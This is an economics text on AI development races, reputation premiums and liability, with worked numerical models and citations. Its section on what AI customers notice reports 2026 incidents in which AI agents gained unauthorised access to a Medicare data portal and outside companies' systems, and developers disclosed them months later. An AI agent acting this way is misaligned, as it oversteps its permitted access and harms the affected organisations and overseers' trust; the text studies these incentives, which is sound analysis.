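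## Race models of when to release and when to pause

In the race models described so far, a developer gives up some safety for speed. Developers also decide when to release a system they have already built, and whether to slow down until safety research catches up. In three models from 2026, this timing is the main choice. Their conclusions differ on how easily rivals can hold back, partly because their assumptions differ about what rivals can see and how they can respond.

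### Test first or release now

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a model of one firm over two periods. The firm has a new AI system that may be unsafe. If it releases the system in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe system before the second period. If it waits, it spends the first period testing the system. The test never fails a safe system but may pass an unsafe one.

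Suppose that each period a safe system earns the firm $1 billion and is worth another $3 billion to customers. An unsafe system does $20 billion of harm, of which the firm has to pay $5 billion. The test catches 80% of unsafe systems. If the two periods count equally, the best choice for both the firm and society is to release immediately when the chance that the system is unsafe is below 20%, to test first when it is between 20% and 50%, and to abandon the system when it is above 50%.

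They match because the numbers satisfy this condition:

external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

External harm, the part of the harm that the firm doesn't pay for, is $15 billion, three times the part it does pay for. Consumer surplus, what customers gain beyond the price, is $3 billion, three times what the firm gains. The firm therefore bears a quarter of the harm and gets a quarter of the benefit, so it weighs one against the other as society would.

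With a liability of $1 billion, the firm would release the system untested whenever the chance of harm was below 56%. With a liability of $20 billion, it would test when the chance was between 6% and 20% and abandon the system above 20%, which is too cautious. The earlier rule that a company's expected loss should equal the whole harm does not apply here, because it was for a company that paid the full cost of the check. In this case, most of the loss from waiting falls on customers, who go without a useful product in the meantime.

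### Fear of missing out

Suppose there is now a second firm, and the two firms' systems rest on such similar methods that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 20%, the liability is still $5 billion, and the test now catches every unsafe system. Firms that sell at the same time split the profit and the liability equally. A firm that releases a safe system early keeps more than half of the market in the second period, for example because its users don't want to switch.

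The table gives each firm's average profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| Share the early firm keeps | Both test | Release while rival tests | Test while rival releases | Both release | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 440 | 160 | 300 | Both release |
| 70% | 400 | 360 | 240 | 300 | Both test or both release |
| 60% | 400 | 280 | 320 | 300 | Both test |

Both firms would earn more if they both tested than if they both released, and society would be better off too. But when the early firm keeps 80% of the market, each firm earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. At 70%, each firm will do what it expects its rival to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome in which both release to fear of missing out, since each firm would rather not release early but is afraid of being late.

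The firms in this example race even though liability is set at the level that would give a single firm the right incentive. Choi and colleagues suggest making a head start less valuable, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download, and encouraging developers to use more varied methods. If varied methods made the two systems' risks independent, the chance that both were safe would be 64% rather than 80%. An early firm would then face a rival less often in the second period, and its head start would be worth $192 million instead of $240 million. Releasing early loses $200 million on average in the first period, so a firm that expects its rival to test would do slightly better by testing too. Governments may have little influence over the value of a head start or the methods developers use, and in that case Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may be justified.

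### Waiting for a rival to go first

Firms can also wait too long. Suppose the systems have a 25% chance of being unsafe, the test catches only 70% of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market. Each firm earns $125 million on average if both release and $56 million if both test. But both firms wait, because a firm that releases alone loses $50 million, while its rival earns $300 million by waiting to see whether the release succeeds before copying it.

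The firm that goes first produces information that its rival gets for free, much as the laboratory's reruns save its competitors from building on a mistake. Early release would also be better for society in this example, because the weak test would let many unsafe systems through later anyway.

That conclusion depends on the harm showing up quickly and on the firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. If a system's safety is a credence quality, the rival learns little from a release. And if the harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best when neither firm releases early.

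### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions' preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

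The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, the leader holds back when safety is close enough behind, its rival catches up, and both then advance with the threshold. Which pattern can last depends on four numbers:

- g is the speed of the threshold as a share of full speed.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits.
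- β is the rate at which a rival's progress at full speed lowers them.
- λ is the rate of disaster while the leader is above the threshold. In the simplest version it doesn't depend on how far above.

Only racing is an equilibrium if λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), and only pacing is an equilibrium if λ is above (1 − g) × α. Both are equilibria if λ is between these two values.

Suppose the threshold moves at half of full speed, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 60% a year, and a rival's lowers them by 40%. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. Racing together adds 10 points of growth, so both firms prefer it to pacing together unless the risk is above 10% a year. But a leader whose rival will race regardless gives up 30 points of growth by slowing to the speed of the threshold, so it slows down only if the risk is above 30% a year.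 Between these two cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

If the risk of disaster were 5% a year, the firms wouldn't want an agreement to slow down even if enforcing it were free. After ten years above the threshold, there would be about a 39% chance that a disaster had happened. The firms accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

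Faster safety research helps in this model because the leader gives up less growth by pacing. If the threshold moves at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 4% and 12%. But starting late can make pacing impossible. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth during a long pause and remain exposed to disaster while it waited.

Both firms in the model know where the threshold is, but real developers have to work it out from research that is increasingly done by AI systems. If a faulty study convinced them that a safeguard worked, they could cross the threshold while believing they were pacing. This gives them a self-interested reason to check safety research, though only in proportion to the profits they stand to lose.

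### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers also have unreleased systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the capability. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gets ahead by six months of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too, but can't close the gap.

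With the numbers above and future profits discounted at 30% a year, the paper's formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Risk of disaster per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 11% | 3 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 35 months |

However long the delay, pacing fails below 10% and can survive at 30% or above. A developer's restraint is hidden from its rivals, just as a product's quality can be hidden from buyers. A developer can therefore gain by letting an outsider report on its unreleased systems, because its rivals then have less reason to race.

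In the model, a hidden system earns no money and poses no danger until its release. Real developers use unreleased systems in their own research, which makes secret progress more tempting than it is in the model. Secret progress is also more dangerous than in the model, because unreleased systems can do harm.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share of its computing power, fixed for the whole race, to spend on making its systems more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers.

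| | Share spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

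The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend 50% on capability, and chose a value for the advantage of arriving early that produces that result. So the model estimates how much longer developers would take if they all followed the rule that was best for them as a group, but it doesn't show that a race would take 18 months. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%, following that rule lowers it to about 4%.

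The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so after 69 months each has about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Even 0.06% of that is more than all the computing power it began with. The rule ignores what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society.

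The race is so much faster because a developer needs a much larger cut in risk before it will accept another month of delay. Gan measures risk on a scale where 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.0025, which covers the cost of getting the profits later. A racing developer needs 0.0825:

- 0.0025 for the cost of getting the profits later
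- 0.0050 because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
- 0.0750 because a month's lead improves its chance of winning the market

Safety audits that don't limit research speed leave these rewards for speed unchanged, so they don't slow the race. Gan applies this argument to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to audits but not to a speed limit.

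Audits could still make the race safer. If they led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, developers in the model would respond by raising their capability share from 50% to 75%. Even so, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4%. The model assumes the extra safety work and doesn't estimate whether audits would produce it.

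One developer can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Publishing every finding immediately would work better in the model, because no developer could get ahead and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real developers would keep some findings private, and that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

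### Developers' proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

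OpenAI also believes safety research can help show whether the whole field should slow down as AI systems get closer to being able to improve themselves. It thinks leading developers should agree on safety principles and share their safety research.

Amodei's proposal closely resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's shared standards could work similarly if they required developers to slow down whenever safety research had fallen behind. Both would have to bind several developers, since Gan's results suggest that one developer's restraint achieves little. They would also have to cover unreleased systems and base any limit on a measure of ability that developers couldn't easily manipulate.

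Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. None of the three models can settle this, because none includes new firms entering the market.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more AI leaders think a slowdown may be necessary but that it is too risky for any developer to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this description is wrong if the risk of disaster is high enough.

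Suppose two sides could each build a superhuman AI. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90 to each side. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for one side.

| | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses while the other builds | −14 | −26 |

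At a 5% risk, a side would break a joint pause because building alone is worth more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worse than the pause, so neither side wants to break it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when

risk of disaster > W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. Here the cutoff is 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%.

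The argument is correct, but the essay's title goes too far, because which game developers are in depends on the payoffs. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model face a prisoner's dilemma when an early firm keeps 80% of the market and a stag hunt when it keeps 70%. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is also much like a stag hunt. Pausing alone gives the worst result in both games, so the view that Axios reports is consistent with either. Once developers have agreed to pause, they need penalties to keep the agreement in place if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt each only needs to be confident that the others are keeping it.

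In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that even an enormous shared disaster doesn't deter a race. The table shows how both this and the essay's seemingly opposite conclusion can be right. If the other side is building anyway, racing at a 20% risk gives −18 and pausing gives −26. The disaster would hit both sides either way, as with the five firms racing to build AGI, so the difference of 8 stays the same however bad the disaster is. Tan studies a race already under way, in which each side assumes that the other will continue, whereas the essay is about what a side would do if it expected the other to pause.

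A more serious problem is that the essay allows only two choices, building and pausing, but a real developer can also go slightly faster than agreed. In Gan's model, a developer that speeds up slightly adds only a little danger and improves its chance of winning, so a voluntary promise to go slowly fails even when the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. But developers in that model can't change speed when a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and the threat of a renewed race may keep them to the agreed pace if they notice cheating soon enough.

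The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If one believes it is 5% and the other 20%, the first will build regardless of what the second does. The second will then race too, since it expects −18 from racing and −26 from pausing alone. One optimistic developer can therefore undo a pause that every other developer wants. Safety research that rivals could check for themselves might narrow the disagreement, but it would help sustain a pause only if it showed that the risk was high.

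## Reputation and the price premium that supports it

When customers find out that a company sold them poor quality, its biggest loss is often the future business of those who leave. The examples so far assumed the size of this loss, but it depends on how much the company was earning from those customers. A company that only breaks even on each sale loses nothing when a customer leaves, so it has little reason to protect its reputation. Reputation keeps a company honest only if the company earns a quality premium, a margin of price over cost that makes staying honest worth more than cheating once.

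### The price that keeps a firm honest

Suppose a firm sells one unit a year and buyers can't judge the quality when they pay. Good quality costs the firm cH = 100 and bad quality costs cL = 60. The firm discounts future profits at r = 10% a year. If it sells bad quality, buyers find out with probability d each year, and after that they never pay it the price of good quality again.

Cheating for one year saves the firm cH − cL, or 40. With probability d, it also costs the firm its premium, p − cH, in every later year. That stream of premiums is worth (p − cH)/r today, so the firm stays honest only if

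d × (p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL

which gives the lowest price that keeps it honest:

p = cH + r × (cH − cL)/d

A firm that plans to cheat every year until buyers catch it faces the same cutoff.

| Chance per year that buyers find out | Premium | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 104 |
| 50% | 8 | 108 |
| 20% | 20 | 120 |
| 5% | 80 | 180 |
| 1% | 400 | 500 |

In the first row, a premium of 4 a year is worth 40 today, the same amount the firm would save by cheating. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived this formula for a range of qualities.

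Klein and Leffler (1981) gave a more general version of the argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assumed nearly ideal conditions, in which buyers share what they know for free, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses them all. Even then, a firm that sells at cost will cheat. Buyers foresee this and pay only 60, so good quality disappears from the market. Klein and Leffler traced the remedy, a price above cost, back to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

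A permanent premium would normally attract new firms, whose competition would eliminate it. In Shapiro's model, the premium survives because a new firm has no reputation and can charge only 60 for its first good unit. It loses 40 on that sale and then earns 4 a year, which is worth 40, so it just breaks even over its lifetime. In Klein and Leffler's version, firms spend the expected profits on advertising and other assets that would be worthless if they lost their customers.

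### When buyers rarely find out

The premium is limited by how much buyers value good quality. Suppose good quality costs 100 to produce, 40 more than bad quality, and is worth 100 more to buyers. Buyers can always get bad quality for 60, so they will pay at most 160 for good quality, and the premium over cost can't exceed 60. That is enough to keep sellers honest only if buyers catch cheating at least 6.7% of the time. If they catch it 5% of the time, the market sells only bad quality, even though good quality is worth more to buyers than it adds in cost.

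So reputation works well for experience goods, but less well as goods become more like credence goods. If buyers never learn a good's quality, no price premium is high enough to sustain it. This is consistent with the student markets, where reputation had less effect than in earlier experiments on experience goods. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something that is hard to detect even after purchase.

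A delay in discovering cheating raises the required premium less than a high chance of never discovering it. If buyers always discover the cheating but take five years to do it, the premium must be 40 × (1.1⁵ − 1), or about 24, compared with 80 when they find out 5% of the time.

Checks are hard to sustain through reputation because skipping one often does no visible damage. In the earlier software example, where half the defects come to light, skipping the check raises the chance of a scandal only from 1% to 5%. If the check costs 40 per unit, the formula with d = 4% gives a premium of 100. The true figure is 110, because even a firm that always checks has a 1% chance of a scandal each year, which makes its reputation worth less.

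A legal minimum on quality can lower the premium. If a rule banned the worst products, so that the cheapest legal one cost 80 to make instead of 60, cheating would save 20 instead of 40, and the premium at 5% detection would fall from 80 to 40. Shapiro weighs this benefit against the loss to buyers who would have preferred the cheaper product.

The argument also assumes that buyers can tell whether the premium is large enough. A price of 104 guarantees good quality if good quality costs 100, but not if it costs 103. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2000) examines what happens when buyers don't know the seller's costs. A good firm can also earn part of its reward from extra customers instead of a higher price. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that high-quality firms have more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly, because fewer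 customers leave disappointed and more arrive by word of mouth.

### Price cuts that buyers believe

Competition usually lowers prices, so it could destroy the premium. Shapiro avoided this by assuming that buyers distrust any new firm that charges too little. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, points out that this distrust isn't fully rational, as Shapiro acknowledged.

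Suppose two firms each have 100 customers and charge 104, and buyers always catch cheating. One firm cuts its price to 102 for one year and attracts all 200 customers. It earns 2 per customer instead of 4, so its profit that year is 200 × 2 = 400, the same as before. If the new customers stay when the firm raises its price back to 104, it earns 800 a year from then on.

Buyers have good reason to trust the cheaper firm. Cheating would save it 200 × 40 = 8,000 and cost it 800 a year in future profits, which are also worth 8,000, so it has exactly as much reason to be honest as it had at 104. The firm has already collected today's price by the time it chooses the quality, so its incentive to be honest comes from the price it expects to charge later.

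The other firm can make the same calculation, and both can repeat it next year. Once everyone expects prices to keep falling, neither firm has a future premium to protect, so good quality becomes impossible to sustain. This result depends on the new customers staying. If all 100 would leave after a year, cheating would save the firm 8,000 and put only 4,000 at risk. Buyers would then expect a firm charging the low price to cheat, and would avoid it.

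Kranton argues that guilds and professional associations may have protected quality by limiting competition, though they also had a self-interested reason to keep prices up. Some experimental evidence supports the worry about price competition. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found more fraud when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though the experts could build reputations.

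### Customers who can leave

In *Reputation and Competition*, Hörner reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition because he starts from a different problem. In his model, a firm that works hard sometimes fails through bad luck, and some firms never try.

Suppose a hard-working firm succeeds 95% of the time and a lazy one 70%, and a customer at first considers the two types equally likely. After 20 successes, the customer is 99.8% sure that the firm works hard. One failure lowers this only to 98.7%. A monopolist in this position can relax, because customers will blame a failure on bad luck. Customers can work this out too, so they stop expecting hard work and the firm loses its good reputation.

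When firms compete, customers can leave a firm without thinking badly of it. A small loss of confidence is enough if rivals with a perfect record charge a similar price. In the equilibrium that Hörner studies, customers leave after a single failure. This gives firms a strong reason to work hard, but it also drives good firms out of business when they eventually have bad luck.

The premium survives in this model because customers take a price cut as a sign that the firm is about to stop putting effort into quality. In Kranton's model, customers consider the firm's future profits and conclude that it is safe to buy at a temporary discount. The two papers therefore disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what buyers infer from a low price.

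Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, shows that both forces can operate in one market. A firm stays honest if the one-time gain from cheating is smaller than the difference in value between a good reputation and a bad one. Competition reduces all three. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers, in millions of dollars:

| | No rivals | A few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
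| Yearly profit with a good reputation | 100 | 70 | 5 |
| Yearly profit with a bad reputation | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the difference at r = 10% | 400 | 600 | 50 |
| One-time gain from cheating | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| What the firm does | Cheats | Stays honest | Cheats |

A monopolist with a bad reputation keeps most of its customers because they have nowhere else to go. If it has a few rivals, those customers can leave. With many rivals, even a firm with a good reputation earns almost nothing. The firm in this example would be better off with a few competitors, because it earns 60 a year as a monopolist that buyers don't trust and 70 when rivals make its promise of good quality believable.

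### One firm's accident, every firm's reputation

So far, this section has described customers who punish only the firm that cheated. But customers sometimes can't tell firms apart, or they conclude from one failure that the whole industry is unsafe. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't identify who made a product, every firm in the industry loses future sales when one firm sells bad quality, so each firm has too little reason to keep its own quality high.

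Suppose an accident at one firm would cost that firm $4 billion in future profits and each of its four competitors $1.5 billion, for an industry total of $10 billion. A safeguard that cuts the chance of the accident by 10 percentage points is worth $1 billion to the industry but only $400 million to that firm. If the safeguard costs $600 million, the firm won't buy it. The competitors' losses are an externality, in addition to any harm to the public.

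The effect reverses if customers can tell the firms apart and switch. The firm responsible might again lose $4 billion, while its rivals gain $3 billion from the customers who leave it. The safeguard is still worth $400 million to that firm, but only $100 million to the industry.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains why a group's bad reputation can last. In the model, employers or customers see each person's record imperfectly, so they also judge people by their group. After a brief burst of corruption, those who took part have tarnished records and less to gain from honesty, so they continue. Newcomers with clean records face the same suspicion, gain too little from honesty, and become corrupt too. The group can stay corrupt long after the original offenders have gone, and a brief crackdown doesn't end the corruption. The model covers members of a group, not accidents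 at rival firms, but the same logic suggests that a careful new AI developer would get little credit if the public had stopped believing any developer's safety claims.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, applies the idea of shared reputation to AI. Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. Such an event would damage the whole industry's reputation, and developers would face a collective action problem because each would bear only part of the damage. They might police one another, as Kranton's associations do, but each would prefer that the others paid for it.

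### What customers of AI developers notice

Customers of an AI developer quickly notice slow service and bad answers to questions they understand. Spending data also suggest that people still direct and supervise most of the work AI does. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that business use of AI is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like other business spending. For ordinary performance, then, d is fairly high and a small premium should be enough.

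It is harder to say whether developers earn that premium. A developer may charge well above the cost of running its current model, but part of that income has to pay for training the next one. In Klein and Leffler's terms, money already spent on training is sunk, while the developer could avoid the cost of the next model by leaving the market. It has something to lose only if its income exceeds its avoidable costs. Expected profits count as much as current ones, though, so even a developer that is losing money may guard its reputation carefully. A developer that expects a race to end within a few years has less reason to do so, because later customers matter less to it.

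Customers may not notice when a system harms someone else. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the responsible agency on September 10, 12 weeks after the access on June 18. The public learned of it from the prime minister on September 23. The deputy prime minister described the effects as relatively minor, since the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). A business using ChatGPT to write reports could not have discovered any of this.

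TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by September 26. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes two other incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later.

A delay of a few months barely weakens the incentive by itself. In the numerical example, if buyers took 15 months instead of 12 to discover cheating, the premium would rise only from 4 to about 5. The bigger problem is the number of incidents that would never have come to light without the developer's help. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports OpenAI published under its own new disclosure framework.

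A developer partly controls how likely its incidents are to be detected. Reports do little to make developers more careful unless customers punish them for the incidents they report, but then a developer can protect its reputation by searching less carefully. Customers could get around this by punishing late or missing reports more than the incidents themselves, but they would need another way to find out about incidents, such as outside auditors.

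### Did the incidents cost developers sales?

No public data seem to show whether any customer cancelled or refused a contract because of the 2026 incidents. In August, Kitson (2026) noted in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published financial figures, so analysts relied on third-party spending data. The main source is Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments for American businesses.

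Ramp's data show no general retreat from AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% to a new peak in October, the first full month after OpenAI's September disclosures. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside companies' systems, topped Ramp's list of the fastest-growing software companies, with adoption up 142% in a year (Ramp, 2026).

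These figures can't rule out a loss. Most of Anthropic's year of growth came before its disclosures, and total spending can rise while customers move from one developer to another. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's adoption rate, 55.9% in September, counts any business in its sample that made a payment for AI that month, so a business that halved its spending on AI would still count. Contracts may also last a year or more, so some customers might not have been able to leave yet. A better test would compare renewals and new contracts at each developer before and after each disclosure, with similar customers of its rivals as a control.

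If most customers did stay, it may be because the known victims were mainly outsiders, or because some customers saw the disclosures as a sign of honesty. Customers may also have lacked a better alternative. In Hörner's model, they discipline a firm by leaving for a rival with a better record, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had similar incidents in 2026.

Incidents can be expensive even if no customers leave. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents. At that rate, a year's search would cost about $180 million. This gives OpenAI a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to search less, which it can do at any time. It would have less control over a penalty imposed by law. Australia has set up a taskforce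 to investigate whether the Medicare breach was illegal and whether Australian laws are adequate for such cases.

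## Liability and insurance

Reputation mainly protects people who can buy from another company. Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes, so it can also protect people who never bought anything. A company that expects to pay for its defects has a reason to look for them even if no customer asks and nobody sees it checking.

### How damages change the decision

In the earlier software example, a $50,000 check cuts the chance of a defect by 8 percentage points, and half of all defects are traced to the company. The company skipped the check because it stood to lose only $1 million from a traced defect. Suppose it instead has to pay damages for the full $2 million of harm. Ignoring any lost business, the check is then worth 8% × 50% × $2 million = $80,000 to the company, so it runs the check.

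In Shavell's general model, a company spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. If the company pays h after every accident, its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, so it chooses that level without anyone telling it which checks to run.

The table applies this to the four checks from the software example. Each row adds one check to those above it. The last three columns give the cost of the checks plus the average damages, in thousands of dollars.

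| | Chance of a defect | Victims trace every defect | Victims trace half | Victims trace half, and the company has only $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10% | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Automated tests | 7% | 150 | 80 | 45 |
| Second engineer | 4% | 110 | 70 | 50 |
| Rerun with fresh data | 2% | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Outside audit | 1% | 115 | 105 | 100 |

If victims trace every defect, the company's cheapest choice is to run the first three checks and skip the audit, which is also best for society. If they trace half the defects, the rerun barely breaks even.

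A court can make up for untraced defects by multiplying damages by 1/d, which raises them from H to H/d, the $4 million worked out earlier. Shavell recommends this for a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not for one that causes harm openly. Too high a multiplier leads to wasteful checks. If damages were $10 million, the company would pay $45,000 for the outside audit, which is worth only $20,000 to society. Courts also have to estimate d, which a company can lower by deleting its records.

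### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

American product law falls between strict liability and negligence. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, explain that since the 1960s a seller has been liable for a dangerous defect largely regardless of how it arose. But the product must be defective, and many scholars think that deciding whether a design was defective amounts to deciding whether the seller was at fault.

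Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when a court can see the care a company took. Suppose the company has $1.2 million, victims trace half of the defects, and the court requires the first three checks. Under strict liability, the company runs only the automated tests, at an average total cost of $52,000. Under negligence, it can spend $50,000 on all three checks and owe nothing, so it runs them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows more generally that negligence can lead some firms to take proper care even if they couldn't pay for all the harm they might do.

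A negligence rule is hard to apply because the court has to know which checks were worth running and whether the company ran them. Some care is invisible to a court, and Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. In software, the $5,000 fake review log described earlier might fool a court as well as customers. Under strict liability the log doesn't help the company, which has to pay for the harm whether or not it ran the checks.

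According to Trout, courts in practice judge negligence largely by comparing a company with the best practice in its industry. If no developer reruns its safety tests, failing to rerun them may not count as negligence. A race to the bottom could therefore lower the legal standard as well as the safety of the products.

Courts also sometimes misjudge how careful a company was. In Shavell's analysis, this tends to make companies too careful, because extra care protects them against a wrong verdict. But if courts mostly see paperwork, a company may protect itself by producing more of it instead of taking more care.

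Negligence also gives careful companies too little reason to hold back a risky product. Suppose a release would bring in $70,000 before the cost of checks, and customers would gain nothing beyond what they pay. The first three checks cost $50,000 and leave a 2% chance of a defect, with an expected harm of $40,000, so the release would cost society $20,000 overall. Under negligence, a company that has done these checks doesn't pay for the harm, so it earns $20,000 and goes ahead. Under strict liability with every defect traced, it would expect to lose $20,000 and would not release the product. If customers gain much more than they pay, full liability can make a company too cautious, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

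### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may do. Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In the software example, a company with only $1 million again values the check at $40,000 and so skips it.

Multiplying the damages to $4 million doesn't help, because the company already can't pay $2 million. Liability gives a company the right incentive only if it can pay H/d, the harm from a defect divided by the chance that victims trace it. If each defect does $2 million of harm and victims trace 5% of them, the company needs $40 million. A company that can compensate every victim who sues may therefore still have too little money for liability to make it careful.

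One remedy is to hold a richer party responsible as well. Shavell gives the example of a large contractor liable for accidents caused by a small subcontractor, which gives the contractor a reason to control the risks. The same rule could make a large technology company liable for harm caused by a small AI laboratory it controls. Governments can also require companies to hold minimum assets, but this may shut out small companies whose work is worth more than the harm it risks.

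Every company is judgment-proof for a large enough catastrophe, meaning that it could not pay for all the harm. If an AI system did $1 trillion of damage and its developer could pay only $300 billion, liability would lead the developer to take into account at most 30% of the harm when deciding how much to spend on safety, even if victims were certain to trace the damage to the developer. Liability would give the developer no incentive to prevent a disaster that also destroyed the developer or the courts.

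### Harm that is hard to trace

Victims sue only if they expect to gain more than the lawsuit costs them. In Shavell's example, an accident does 100 of harm, a lawsuit costs the victim 200, and a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of an accident from 100% to 1%. No victim sues, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution and society loses 100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total cost, including lawsuits, would average 4. Combining many small claims into one lawsuit can solve this problem. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) mentions a settlement that covered about six million users of diet drugs. But people can join a lawsuit only if they know something has harmed them.

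Developers can also escape liability when nobody can tell what caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. Suppose a company has a 6% chance each year of a break-in by hackers working without AI, and a developer's poorly tested model adds another 4%. If a break-in happens and nobody can tell which kind it was, there is a 40% chance that the model caused it. That is below the threshold, so the developer never pays for these break-ins, and liability gives it no financial reason to test the model better.

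Courts could instead make the developer pay 40% of the damage. If a break-in costs $2 million, the developer then faces a 10% chance of paying $800,000. That averages $80,000 a year, which equals the harm its model adds (4% of $2 million).

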